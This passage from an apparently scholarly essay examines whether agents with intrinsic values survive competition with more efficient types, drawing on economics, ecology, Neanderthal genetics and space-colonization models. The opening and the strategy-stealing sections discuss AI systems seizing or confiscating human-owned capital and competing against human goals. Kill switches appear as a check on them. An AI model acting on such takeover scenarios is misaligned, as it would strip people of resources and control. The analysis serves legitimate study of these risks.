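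Several recent analyses discuss this case with humans as the owners and AI systems as the more productive type. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but objects to the assumption that private property will be respected indefinitely and at unlimited scale. If AI systems may own property, he expects them to end up with all the capital even if everyone respects human property. If they may not, he thinks it would be hard for them to trade at all. He also thinks they might at some point agree to confiscate what humans still have while respecting each other's claims. But he points out that in such a rich economy, a very small tax would keep every living human in great comfort, as long as somebody could enforce it.

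*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an AI economy and a human economy side by side on one planet. They might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI could then seize all physical capital and set human incomes as it pleased, possibly at zero. The paper then compares policies, assuming that this doesn't happen. That assumption is reasonable in a study of taxes and benefits, but it means we can't use such studies to estimate how likely owners are to keep their property.

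Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, are less pessimistic. They note that almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, most of all the elderly, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing. The payments continue because each taxpayer supports a legal system that punishes the others for cheating. But the same reasoning suggests that a shock could upset the arrangement, so they rank ways of sharing wealth by how much control people have over the capital itself. A monthly payment gives very little control, shares in companies give more, and a switch that lets owners shut down or destroy their machines gives the most. Owners with such a switch would still have bargaining power, as workers do when they can strike.

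Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, offers a reason for the stronger side to hold back. If AI systems hold property under the same law as humans, those that consider robbing the humans have to ask who would be next. This works best if each of them might one day be the weaker party, and less well if they can draw a clear line between themselves and the victims. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) brings up the British settlers in Tasmania, who maintained a working property system among themselves while taking nearly all the island's land. Within about thirty years, only a few hundred of several thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians remained. But the settlers had never treated the Tasmanians as owners under their own law, so the case is better evidence that exclusion from a property system is dangerous than that inclusion gives weak protection.

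Owners can also lose their position peacefully. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humans to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners didn't understand well, and much of it went to the industrialists who did. The essay argues that incumbents can keep their share only if they capture all new value. If they lose 1 per cent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, it halves after 69 rounds.

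In the comments, one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that most of the old landed class has disappeared. The essay predicts that humans will grow richer in absolute terms while their share of the total falls, and it adds that a minor rich person with a country house probably lives better today than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. So the aristocrats mainly illustrate Bostrom's second sense. They also illustrate owners becoming something else, since some became industrialists.

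### Inferior competitors that persist

Plants in the same industry can differ widely in efficiency, which we would not expect if competition always eliminated the less efficient. *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review by the economist Chad Syverson, reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Studies of China and India found gaps of more than five to one.

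These figures show that efficiency can differ widely within an industry at any given time, but not that the same inefficient firms last. Syverson also reports that less productive firms are more likely to close, and that a firm's productivity in one year only partly predicts its productivity in the next, with a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8. If a productivity gap shrank to 0.7 of its size each year, about a sixth of it would be left after five years. Many inefficient firms improve or close, and new ones replace them. Inefficient firms could therefore always be present even if each one soon failed, much as Hutchinson's shore plankton could reappear every year in open water where they always lost.

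Weak firms can also survive when their customers can't easily switch. Syverson studied this in *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004) using ready-mixed concrete, which suppliers can't carry far before it sets. Where many plants were close together and builders had more choice, the least productive plants were missing and productivity varied less. The exclusion principle predicts this, because plants in such places come closer to sharing one niche.

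Introduced species provide a longer record. In *Biotic Globalization* (2003), the ecologist Mark Davis found many well-documented extinctions of native species caused by introduced predators and diseases, especially on islands and in lakes, but surprisingly few that anyone could attribute to competition. In *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008), Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reached a similar conclusion for islands. In New Zealand, for instance, about 2,000 introduced plant species had established themselves in the wild, roughly matching the number of native ones, and only three native plants were known to have died out.

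This is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it looks, because the premise applies only where two types share a niche and efficiency alone decides between them. Native and introduced plants may do best in different soils or seasons. The record does show that competitors usually survive for a century or more after a successful newcomer arrives, so the arrival of a stronger rival is not enough to infer extinction.

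Some extinctions caused by competition may also not have happened yet. Davis himself suggested that competition might take longer than predation to drive a species extinct. Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine examined this possibility in *Plant Invasions and Extinction Debts* (2013), using measurements from a Californian landscape that European grasses had invaded. Native plants survived there in scattered patches that were poorly suited to the grasses, but the patches had become smaller and seeds had more trouble travelling between them. In Gilbert and Levine's model, native species could be certain to die out and still take hundreds of years to do so.

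Davis's contrast between predators and competitors resembles the one between robbery and slower growth. A predator kills members of a native species, whereas a competitor uses resources they might have had. The general war over resources that Bostrom imagines is closer to predation, so the survival of many native plants against stronger competitors is little reason to expect eudaemonic agents to survive such a war.

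## Surviving by losing one's values

Unlike a Californian wildflower being displaced by European grasses, an agent that is losing to a more efficient type may be able to join that type. If so, premise 5 of the argument, that members cannot change type, is false. Bostrom allows for this in his parenthetical remark about agents who survive by giving up their eudaemonic inclinations. Whether switching types counts as survival depends on whether we are tracking individuals, lineages or types.

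### Individual, lineage and type

An individual survives as long as that particular agent exists. A lineage survives as long as the individual has living descendants, including copies. A type survives as long as some agent has its defining traits, regardless of that agent's ancestry.

An individual, its lineage and its type can each outlast the others. A eudaemonic upload that permanently gives up music and friendship, and stops caring about them, survives as an individual, but its type has lost a member. If the upload keeps its values but all its copies become fitness-maximizers, its lineage may flourish while its type dies with it. The type could also outlive every purely eudaemonic lineage if some descendants of fitness-maximizers took up music.

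Suppose one in a thousand offspring of each type switches to the other type, and fitness-maximizers leave 1 per cent more offspring per generation. The eudaemonic share of the population then settles at about 9 per cent. After 300 generations, only about one eudaemonic agent in twenty has an unbroken line of eudaemonic ancestors. The type lasts because some offspring of fitness-maximizers keep switching to it, and without them its share would fall towards zero. Bostrom likewise says that any flow of agents out of the eudaemonic type needs at least as large a flow into it.

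Conversion therefore keeps the agent alive but leaves its type with one fewer member. An agent who cares mainly about staying alive may find this acceptable. Bostrom worries about how much worthwhile life the future will contain, so he counts conversion as one of the ways the future could go badly.

### How agents come to lose their values

A lineage can lose its values without anybody changing their mind. Copies of an upload start out identical, but their experiences differ, and some may end up slightly less fond of play than others. If the less playful copies get more work and can afford to make more copies of themselves, the average fondness for play falls with each generation. Assadi compares this to whales losing their feet once feet served no purpose, and expects that digital minds might likewise lose "vestigial goals". He adds that stopping the competition later would not undo the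 change, because whoever then chose the future would do so by the values competition had given them.

Imitation can work faster than selection, since agents can copy a successful rival without waiting for anyone to die. Assadi thinks choice and imitation shape the modern world more than selection does, because technology changes too quickly for the practices best suited to one stage to take over before the next begins. If technological change slowed or stopped, he argues, selection might have time to work again. Behaviour is the easiest thing to copy. A eudaemonic firm can adopt a rival's working hours while its members still value leisure, but children who grow up among people who never rest may not learn to value it. Imitation might therefore change behaviour first and values a generation later.

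Agents might also edit their values on purpose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This is easiest to imagine for digital people, whose preferences are part of their code. An upload that wanted to win could delete its love of music. But the same technique can protect a value. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith, and a person who chooses to have both a desire to obey a certain teacher and a desire to keep that desire. Whether self-modification destroys eudaemonic values depends on what the agents already want when they begin.

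Agents may give up their values before anyone has beaten them, which we can call anticipatory surrender. Bostrom describes how states could do this. A state could tax or ban fitness-maximizers within its borders, but unless its rules happened to maximize its total output, it would fall behind states without such rules. Selection would then act among states instead of among agents. If the eudaemonic states foresee this and surrender, changes that would have taken evolution a long time could happen almost immediately.

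Surrender may not be rational. Suppose a state expects to fall in 200 years if it keeps its theatres and universities, and to last indefinitely if it closes them for ever. If it values only what goes on in them, surrender gains it nothing, because 200 years of those activities are better than none. It has a reason to surrender only if it also values survival for its own sake, or expects to reopen the theatres one day. In the second case it is keeping its values without acting on them, which is suppression. But people within a state have different aims, so a government that wants to stay in power might close the theatres even if most citizens would prefer the 200 years.

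Surrender could also happen by mistake. Two eudaemonic states may both cut back because each expects the other to do so and become stronger, even though neither had planned to and no fitness-maximizer was threatening them. The type could then disappear even if no competitor was more efficient to begin with.

### Replacing one module at a time

Outsourcing is the hardest of these routes to classify, because an agent can take it in steps too small to look like a change of type. An upload that enjoys chess and conversation might replace its faculties one by one with hired modules. It begins with arithmetic and loses nothing it cares about, just as a mathematician loses nothing by using a calculator. Next it hires a language module to phrase its thoughts. If it used to enjoy finding the right word, it loses that pleasure but keeps the others. Then an executive module takes over its affairs, perhaps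 serving its goals better than the upload did. Finally, it replaces even the parts that enjoyed chess and conversation, because they take up processing time.

When the eudaemonic agent disappeared depends on what defines its type. If goals define it, the type lasts until somebody changes the record of those goals or the executive module stops consulting that record. If behaviour defines it, the type ends when the upload does something for its own sake for the last time. Bostrom's definition also requires consciousness, which could end before the goals or the behaviour do. An executive module might go on buying concert tickets for an upload that no longer hears anything. The type would then be gone by Bostrom's definition, even though the goals were intact and the module was still acting on them.

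Possibly no single module marks the change from one type to the other, just as no single hair separates a bald man from one who isn't, but the change would still be real. A vague boundary is dangerous mainly because the upload decides one step at a time, comparing a small gain in income with a small loss measured against its previous state. It might accept every step of a sequence that it would have refused as a whole. To notice this, it would have to compare itself with the original upload.

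The individual may not survive outsourcing either. By the end, most of the upload's working parts come from other minds, and it is debatable whether the upload has adapted or has been replaced by a group of other minds that now owns its assets. Conversion by outsourcing is therefore a doubtful counterexample to premise 5, since it may save neither the type nor the individual.

### Foragers and farmers

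Assadi's example of the hunter-gatherers can be checked against ancient DNA. Farming began around 8500 BC in south-eastern Anatolia and Syria and reached Central Europe about 3,000 years later. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether local foragers had taken it up or farmers had moved in. Robinson (2010), in *Ancient DNA Indicates Farmers, not Just Farming, Spread West*, reported on a study of DNA from an ancient German graveyard that strongly supported migration. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, likewise describe the ancient DNA as supporting migration and a large-scale replacement of foragers. So farming seems to have spread through Central Europe mostly because farmers migrated there, and conversion played a smaller part than Assadi's summary that foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming might suggest.

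The replacement was slow. In *2000 Years of Parallel Societies in Stone Age Central Europe*, Bollongino, Nehlich and colleagues (2013) examined the remains of 29 people from the Blätterhöhle, a burial cave at Hagen in Germany. Some had lived before farming arrived and others long after, between about 4000 and 2900 BC. The team used chemical traces in the bones to infer what each person had eaten. They also read mitochondrial DNA, which records only the maternal line.

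The later burials fell into two groups by diet. Nine people had eaten mostly freshwater fish, and all nine had maternal lines typical of European foragers. Thirteen had eaten like farmers, probably living largely on domesticated animals. Of the eleven farmers whose maternal line could be classified, three belonged to the foragers' group of lineages. Foragers were thus still living near farmers, and burying their dead in the same cave, some 2,000 years after farming reached the region.

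The three farmers with forager ancestry illustrate how a lineage can change type. Bollongino and colleagues point to recent societies in which foragers and farmers live side by side. Forager women sometimes marry into farming communities, but forager men rarely do, and farming women tend to see marrying into a forager group as a loss of status. The evidence from the cave fits this pattern, since none of the fish-eaters had a farmer's maternal line. According to *European hunter-gatherers and immigrant farmers lived side-by-side* (2013), a press release from University College London, the foragers' way of life lasted in Central Europe until about 5,000 years ago, but people there still carry some of their genes.

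The long coexistence is poor evidence against competitive exclusion, because people who fish and people who herd cattle depend on different resources. Bollongino and colleagues describe the two groups as living in distinct niches. We also learn little about values from this case, because bones can show what a woman ate and who her maternal ancestors were, but not whether a forager who married a herder taught her children her songs. She left her type if we define it by how its members got their food, but we can't tell whether she left it if we define it by what they cared about.

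### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared around 40,000 years ago. According to Stanford University (2016), they disappeared within about 5,000 years of modern humans arriving in Europe. Researchers have explained the disappearance both as exclusion by a superior competitor and as absorption through interbreeding.

*Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) concludes that Neanderthals died out because of competition with modern humans rather than climate. Banks and colleagues sorted archaeological sites into three climatic phases between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago, and used simulated climates to estimate where each population could have lived. In the last phase the weather became milder, and they estimated that Neanderthals could have lived across a larger area than they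 occupied. Instead, the Neanderthals' range shrank to the Mediterranean while modern humans spread. But the researchers could test the crucial projection against only five Neanderthal sites, and the probabilities they list for it, between 0.06 and 0.14, are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Their "species" was a set of tools and settlement habits that a population shared and handed down, so in this report's terms the method tracks a type rather than a lineage. If a band of Neanderthals had adopted all the modern humans' tools and their camps had come to look like modern human sites, the maps would have shown a Neanderthal retreat even though nobody had died.

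Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added a level of culture to the Lotka-Volterra competition equations. According to Popular Archaeology, a small group of modern humans could completely displace a larger Neanderthal population in this model if its cultural advantage was big enough. The news report *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) describes a feedback loop in which cultural advantage led to dominance, which increased the advantage. It adds that nobody knows why the Neanderthals did not copy the better culture. Premise 5 raises the same question about agents, because a cultural advantage lasts only as long as the losing side fails to imitate it. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that a sizable minority of archaeologists doubt there was such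 an advantage.

Neanderthals might have died out without any competition. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient*, found that the small size of their population could have been enough, even if they had been modern humans' equals in every mental and cultural respect. (An Allee effect is a disadvantage of being few, such as difficulty in finding a mate.)

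The absorption model needs no advantage either. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, imagine Neanderthal tribes that modern humans join in small numbers at regular intervals. If newcomers make up a fraction χ (chi) of the tribe each time and everyone has children at the same rate, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left after J arrivals is

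(1 − χ)^J

If each group of newcomers makes up 2 per cent of the population and one group arrives every 50 years, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool falls to half a per cent after 262 arrivals, or about 13,000 years. At that point 99 per cent of people carry no Neanderthal variant at a given place in the genome. Amadei and colleagues found that newcomer fractions between 0.8 and 8 per cent were enough to produce this result within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

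The newest genetic evidence makes this hard to believe as a general account. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France, some of whom lived when modern humans were already in the region. Recent interbreeding should have left long stretches of modern human DNA in some of these Neanderthals, but the tests found none. Researchers now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans with known genomes who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

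Amadei and colleagues suggested that the late Neanderthals then known to have little modern human ancestry came from isolated groups that the newcomers had not reached. That explanation is harder to defend for 16 individuals, though the sample is still small. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer several explanations for the imbalance, one of which is that the children of mixed couples grew up mainly in modern human groups. A few Neanderthal lineages would then have survived by joining the other population, while the Neanderthals who stayed among their own people died out. The same genomes show no build-up of harmful mutations over time, which counts against slow genetic decay as the main cause of their extinction but doesn't rule out the other hazards of a small population that Vaesen and colleagues modelled.

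We can't infer from any of this what Neanderthals valued, or whether their descendants among modern humans valued anything similar. But the absorption model may be more useful for thinking about values than about Neanderthals. Suppose a eudaemonic community accepts newcomers with other values, 2 per cent at a time, and children take their values from random members of the community. By the same formula, the original values all but vanish after 262 rounds. Neither group has to be more efficient for this to happen, so the eudaemonic type could disappear even if premise 1 of the argument were false.

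### Defences against losing values

Uploads would have protections that foragers and Neanderthals lacked. Bostrom thinks they could make copying errors negligible by checking each copy against the original several times before running it. If one check misses a faulty copy once in a million times, three independent checks would all miss it once in a million million million times. Self-replicating machines could have encrypted control systems, so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of creating a new variant.

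Long lives would also help values last. MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long a set of values can last, because the people who replace the dead usually disagree with them about something. Digital minds need not age, and those that wanted successors could design them with exactly the preferences they wished to pass on. MacAskill's Forethought essay also describes a way to guard against drift in an AI system that enforces a constitution. Its makers would store copies of the original in several places and occasionally reload one to check whether the versions in use still had the same goals. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

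Bostrom suggests that agents make "safety pacts" before they change themselves. An upload that is about to install a new capacity could give agents it trusts the power to undo the change if they judge that the upload would not have approved of the result beforehand. The trusted agent could be a copy of the upload, with authority to reverse the change within a set period. This would help against outsourcing by small steps if the copy compared every new version with the original rather than the previous one. But some effects might appear only after the period had ended. The copy would also have to stay as it was, and might not understand what the changed upload had learned.

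Bostrom doubts that such measures would be enough. Perfect copying prevents random mutations, but new variants also arise when agents learn, grow up, meet new ideas, enhance themselves or combine modules in untried ways. Preventing all of these might require a society to ban experiments and never reorganize, which he considers undesirable in itself. The measures would also come too late if the original population included a few people who wanted to multiply above all else, as he thinks it surely would.

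MacAskill gives a reason why the problem might shrink with time. A civilization that had made every important discovery would face fewer surprises and have less need to change itself. But it would still have to keep its values intact until then, and uploads might change fastest during that period.

The better these defences work, the closer premise 5 comes to being true, because an agent that can't lose its values can't save itself by changing type. If the other premises hold, agents with perfectly secure eudaemonic values die out with those values intact. Harris's condition that programs sometimes make locked copies of themselves has the same limitation, since an exact copy of a losing design will also lose. Protection against drift therefore helps eudaemonic agents only if something else protects them from their competitors.

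### Whether changed values are a loss

One might reply that values have always changed, often for the better, and that we should not decide what our distant successors care about. MacAskill takes this worry seriously. He cites Max Planck's idea that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and suggests moral progress may work the same way. If so, designing successors to share our values could entrench our mistakes.

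This is a good reason not to freeze every value, but it doesn't make the losses in Bostrom's scenarios harmless. People who give up a belief after hearing a better argument do so partly because the argument is good, whereas a value that disappears because its holders earned 1 per cent less isn't lost on its merits, except by luck. Competition may sometimes favour better values, as it might favour honesty where traders can check each other's records, but it would also remove equally good values that happened to lower their holders' earnings.

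Asking the agents does not settle the matter, because after the change they will probably judge it by their new values and approve. MacAskill notes that designers could create a population that sincerely endorses whatever regime it lives under. Bostrom's safety pacts rely on the agent's judgement before the change, which is harder to manipulate but tends to favour the agent's existing values. A slaveholder with such a pact might have reversed his own conversion to abolitionism. Bostrom suggests comparing the pacts with ideal observer theory, which judges values by what a fully informed and impartial person would approve of. That standard would allow values to improve, but no such person is available to consult.

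How much these doubts matter depends on what the agents lose. If uploads gave up chess for some new pleasure that we can't imagine, we would have little reason to object. In the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, they would still be conscious but would have replaced nearly everything they enjoyed with drudgery, and it is hard to see what they would have gained. In the world of the Mindless Outsourcers, nobody is conscious, so the new values could not be better for anyone.

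## Surviving by suppressing one's values

An agent that keeps its values but stops acting on them can compete like a fitness-maximizer without becoming one. This casts doubt on premise 1 of the argument, because the efficiency gap comes from how eudaemonic agents behave, and this agent behaves just as its rivals do. Bostrom's parenthesis mentions only permanent suppression, which gains the agent nothing but its own survival. Temporary suppression is more attractive, since an agent that gives up music for a century and then has a thousand years of it has lost little.

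For a long time, an observer could not tell the two kinds of agent apart. The difference between them depends on whether the competition ever ends, and on whether an agent that has kept pace can spend some of its gains without losing the rest.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a race to colonize space would end, and that a civilization with good values could wait until then to act on them. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the two would be almost equally competitive, even though the Locusts devote no resources to welfare. The Eudaimonians could also expand at close to top speed, and begin to produce welfare only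 when they had reached the most distant galaxies within their range.

The argument depends on how much this plan would slow the Eudaimonians down. Both civilizations send out self-replicating probes, which land at a star, build more probes from local material and launch them onwards. Each probe needs an AI system and a vast store of astronomical and technical information. Instructions to produce welfare at the end might enlarge that store by a billionth, and the store is a small part of a probe that also carries fuel, engines and shielding. As an illustration, Shulman supposed that the instructions slowed the Eudaimonians by a trillionth. They would then fall 0.01 light year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years. At nearly the speed of light, that is a delay of less than four days, which would matter far less than meteorite damage and the uneven spacing of stars.

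But if the race went on long enough, even this handicap would be fatal. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light years apart, their probes fly in straight lines, and each star goes to whoever arrives first. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a small fraction p, the Locusts eventually surround them, and the farthest star the Eudaimonians can claim is about 10/p light years from home.

| Speed the Eudaimonians lose | Farthest star they can claim |
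|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 1,000 light years |
| 1 part in a million | 10 million light years |
| 1 part in a billion | 10 billion light years |
| 1 part in a trillion | 10 trillion light years |

Shulman answers that the universe doesn't offer that much room. Because space is expanding, galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, and probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light years. With a handicap of a trillionth, the Eudaimonians would run out of reachable galaxies long before the Locusts could surround them, and each side would get about half. With a handicap of 1 per cent, the Eudaimonians would end up in a bubble 1,000 light years across. The figures in the table leave out the effect of cosmic expansion on travel times, but they suggest that the handicap can't be much more than one part in a billion, given that starting distance.

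### What remains behind the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that Shulman's plan could work. He said that those who control much of the initial frontier can control much of the resources that remain unburned, if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else. They must not use a star's resources for welfare until that star is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming a probe to wait is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

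Hanson had already modelled such a frontier. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that colonies differ in their values, act independently and can't enforce property rights in unclaimed stars. Colonists land a "seed" at a star, build up resources there and launch new seeds. The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R/(C × A)

Here R is what the colony has left after building its launch facility, C is the amount each additional seed uses, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey.

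Suppose a colony has a million units of resources, each seed takes 10 units to build, and one seed in 1,000 survives. G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, is then 100. The colony could trade some of those survivors for speed by launching earlier, with fewer resources, or by building faster seeds that use more resources and fail more often. Colonies that did so would pull ahead, and their descendants would take over the frontier. The pressure to hurry stops only when G has fallen to 1. At the leading edge, an average of only one seed per colony therefore survives, and the colonists have turned the rest of their resources into speed.

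Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that the race selected for, so they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations. They will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the frontier, but they discount returns that fall behind it. The Eudaimonians need the opposite preference, since everything they want to do happens in places the frontier has already passed.

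Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, considers colonists who stay behind the frontier. A lineage can divert a tiny fraction of its resources to settlers at stars far behind the frontier and remain competitive for a long time, because selection against this is weak. The settlers can develop their star, repel later arrivals and repopulate deserted neighbouring stars. Which type fills a region would depend on how common it was at the frontier and how often it left settlers behind. Suppose Eudaimonians make up 30 per cent of the frontier and leave settlers at every star, while Locusts make up 70 per cent and leave them at one star in a hundred. The Eudaimonians would hold 0.3/(0.3 + 0.007), or about 98 per cent, of the settled stars. This could happen even if the Locusts won the race, though the territory left to others would lack its best fuel.

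Weak selection still adds up over many generations, as the small difference in interest did in Hardin's savings bank. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. The paper contrasts this with a model in which probes travel very far and need few generations. The strategy in that model uses limited resources and isn't optimized for speed, so competition within the expanding civilization might still change it.

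### Whether selection favours patience

Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, argued more generally in 2013 that whatever an agent wants in the distant future, it has reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything. Animals plan poorly, so the ones that spread were those that wanted food and mates for their own sake. An agent that plans well can pursue growth without wanting it for its own sake. Christiano concluded that selection among such agents favours patience, not selfishness, because those who care most about the distant future will save for it and design their successors with it in mind, and so will have the most influence over it. Becker's economy, in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital, is an example.

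Hanson's blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* finds little sign of this strategy so far. Financial returns have long been well above economic growth rates. At a return of 5 per cent in an economy growing at 3 per cent, a fund that reinvested everything would increase its share of the world's wealth a thousandfold in about 360 years. Hanson asks why nations, religions and firms, which can outlive their members, have not reinvested more.

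One possible explanation is that genes still set how much people discount the future. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so selection would lead a parent to value a gain to the child about half as much as a gain to themselves now. Over a 30-year generation, that is a discount of about 2.3 per cent a year. Another explanation is that people plan so badly for the long term, and steal from accumulated funds so readily, that groups have learned not to trust such plans or funds. Hanson leans towards a compromise, in which cultures have found ways to invest in the distant future in a few areas, such as the religious teaching of children, but no general method. Uploads that copied themselves would escape the genetic discount. But the managers of a fund that had to stay unspent for centuries would still be tempted to take from it, unless its owners could make them as reliable as Shulman's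 probes.

Patience may also help the wrong agents. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticizes Christiano's argument using the replicator equation, which describes how a group's share of a population changes:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is the group's share, f is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. In Crawford's example, people who care about the distant future and have good values start as 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics, who also care about the distant future, start as 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The people with good values rise to just over 20 per cent and then decline. The equation implies that fanatics already make up half the population at that peak.

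Crawford grants that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and fall back to 0.8 between turns. Each starts with 9.5 per cent of the population, and the people with good values start with the remaining 5 per cent. Each fanatical group averages a rate of 0.92, so the people with good values, who spread at a steady 1.5, overtake them all. Either side can win in the model, depending on rates that nobody knows how to estimate.

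His stronger objection in the Eudaimonians' case concerns caution. People who care about the distant future, and realize how little they know about it, have reason to hesitate before taking drastic, irreversible steps that people with short-term aims may take without thinking about the consequences. If the Eudaimonians spent ten years debating whether to launch their probes, the delay would set them back as much as losing a billionth of their speed over 10 billion light years, which is a thousand times the setback from carrying Shulman's instructions.

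### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano later based a wider assumption on the same idea. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that its holders can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

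The name comes from a proof about certain symmetric games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Christiano begins with a world in which AI systems of this kind control 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99. He uses an argument by Jessica Taylor, who divides the humans into 99 groups, each controlling as much as the AI systems do. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI systems, all hundred parties can expect equal shares, so humans can expect 99 per cent of the future.

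Humans also care about the present, which might put them at a disadvantage. Christiano suggests counting only the part of their preferences that concerns the long term. AI systems that care more about the long term might then get a one-time advantage, but competition would otherwise work the same way. Suppose the humans spend nine tenths of their resources on the present at the start, and the AI spends nothing. The humans then have 9.9 units to the AI's 1, and can still expect about 91 per cent of the future. Repeating such spending every year would keep reducing their share.

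In the comments, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage for the AI systems could deprive humans of much of the future's potential value. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, especially if the AI systems helping them deferred to their mistakes. Christiano acknowledged that people might also hand their resources to an AI system with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

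Carlsmith lists more ways the assumption could fail. The most competitive strategy might itself require suffering or tyranny, so good agents would have to sacrifice something they care about and their rivals don't. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others. And an agent that doesn't care what its successors value needn't spend resources guarding against value drift.

That last saving could decide Shulman's race. If the Eudaimonians stopped one day every century to check that their newest probes still had the right goals, they would lose one part in 36,500 of their speed. Under the assumptions of the table above, they could claim stars up to 365,000 light years away, which is outside the Milky Way but well short of the Andromeda galaxy. They would do much better if they could check the probes in flight, or fly so far at a time that they rarely needed a new generation of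 probes.

### Rivals who burn the prize

Copying a rival's behavior works best when the rival also wants to have resources left to use. Carlsmith's example is an agent that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. It competes for resources just as a eudaemonic agent would, and differs only in what it finally makes from them. If both were using up resources to get ahead of each other, both would gain from an agreement to slow down.

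Agents with what Carlsmith calls locust-like values want to grow and consume as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they take. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, so an offer to save the galaxy gives them nothing they want. Eudaemonic agents may fall behind if they don't copy this strategy, but copying it destroys what they were competing for.

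Shulman gave a partial answer. His Eudaimonians would also burn resources at first, as long as this increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives. But they would stop well before the end, since extra speed is worth little when few unclaimed galaxies are left. The outer half of a sphere's radius contains seven eighths of its volume, so if the Eudaimonians burned everything they found on the first half of their journey and kept everything on the second half, they would still have most of their territory.

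A civilization also loses less by slowing down late than by starting slow. If its rival starts 10 light years away, being 1 per cent slower from the outset is disastrous. By the halfway point, though, the two frontiers are billions of light years wide, and the faster side has too little time left to surround the slower one. How much a civilization loses by restraint also depends on how much speed the burning would add. Probes that already travel at nearly the speed of light can gain almost none, though burning might still let them build and launch their successors sooner.

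Carlsmith admits that he chose locust-like values because they defeat coordination, and that we should expect some possible set of values to have an advantage over good ones. Perhaps nobody will ever create an agent with exactly the locust-like values he describes. But he suspects that competition pushes agents toward them. An agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that still treats growth as a means, so a population could gradually become more locust-like.

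The Eudaimonians benefit from their territory only if they can hold it. One reply to Carlsmith's talk estimates an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and concludes that letting locust-like agents compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Hanson likewise assumes that defending even a moderately developed star takes far fewer resources than invading it, since few seeds survive the journey. Attackers might destroy such a colony with long-range weapons, but they would not capture its resources that way.

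Hanson's reasoning shows that an invader would lose more than it gained, which deters rivals that want more resources. But Carlsmith remarks that locust-like agents may enjoy building weapons for its own sake. Selection offers some protection even against them, because a lineage that kept attacking fortified stars at a loss would grow more slowly than one that flew past. Carlsmith is wary of anyone who claims to know that defence will be easier than attack, and nobody has evidence about war between stars. Another comment on his talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. If a small group could trigger it, a strong defence of one's own stars would not help.

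### When to start spending

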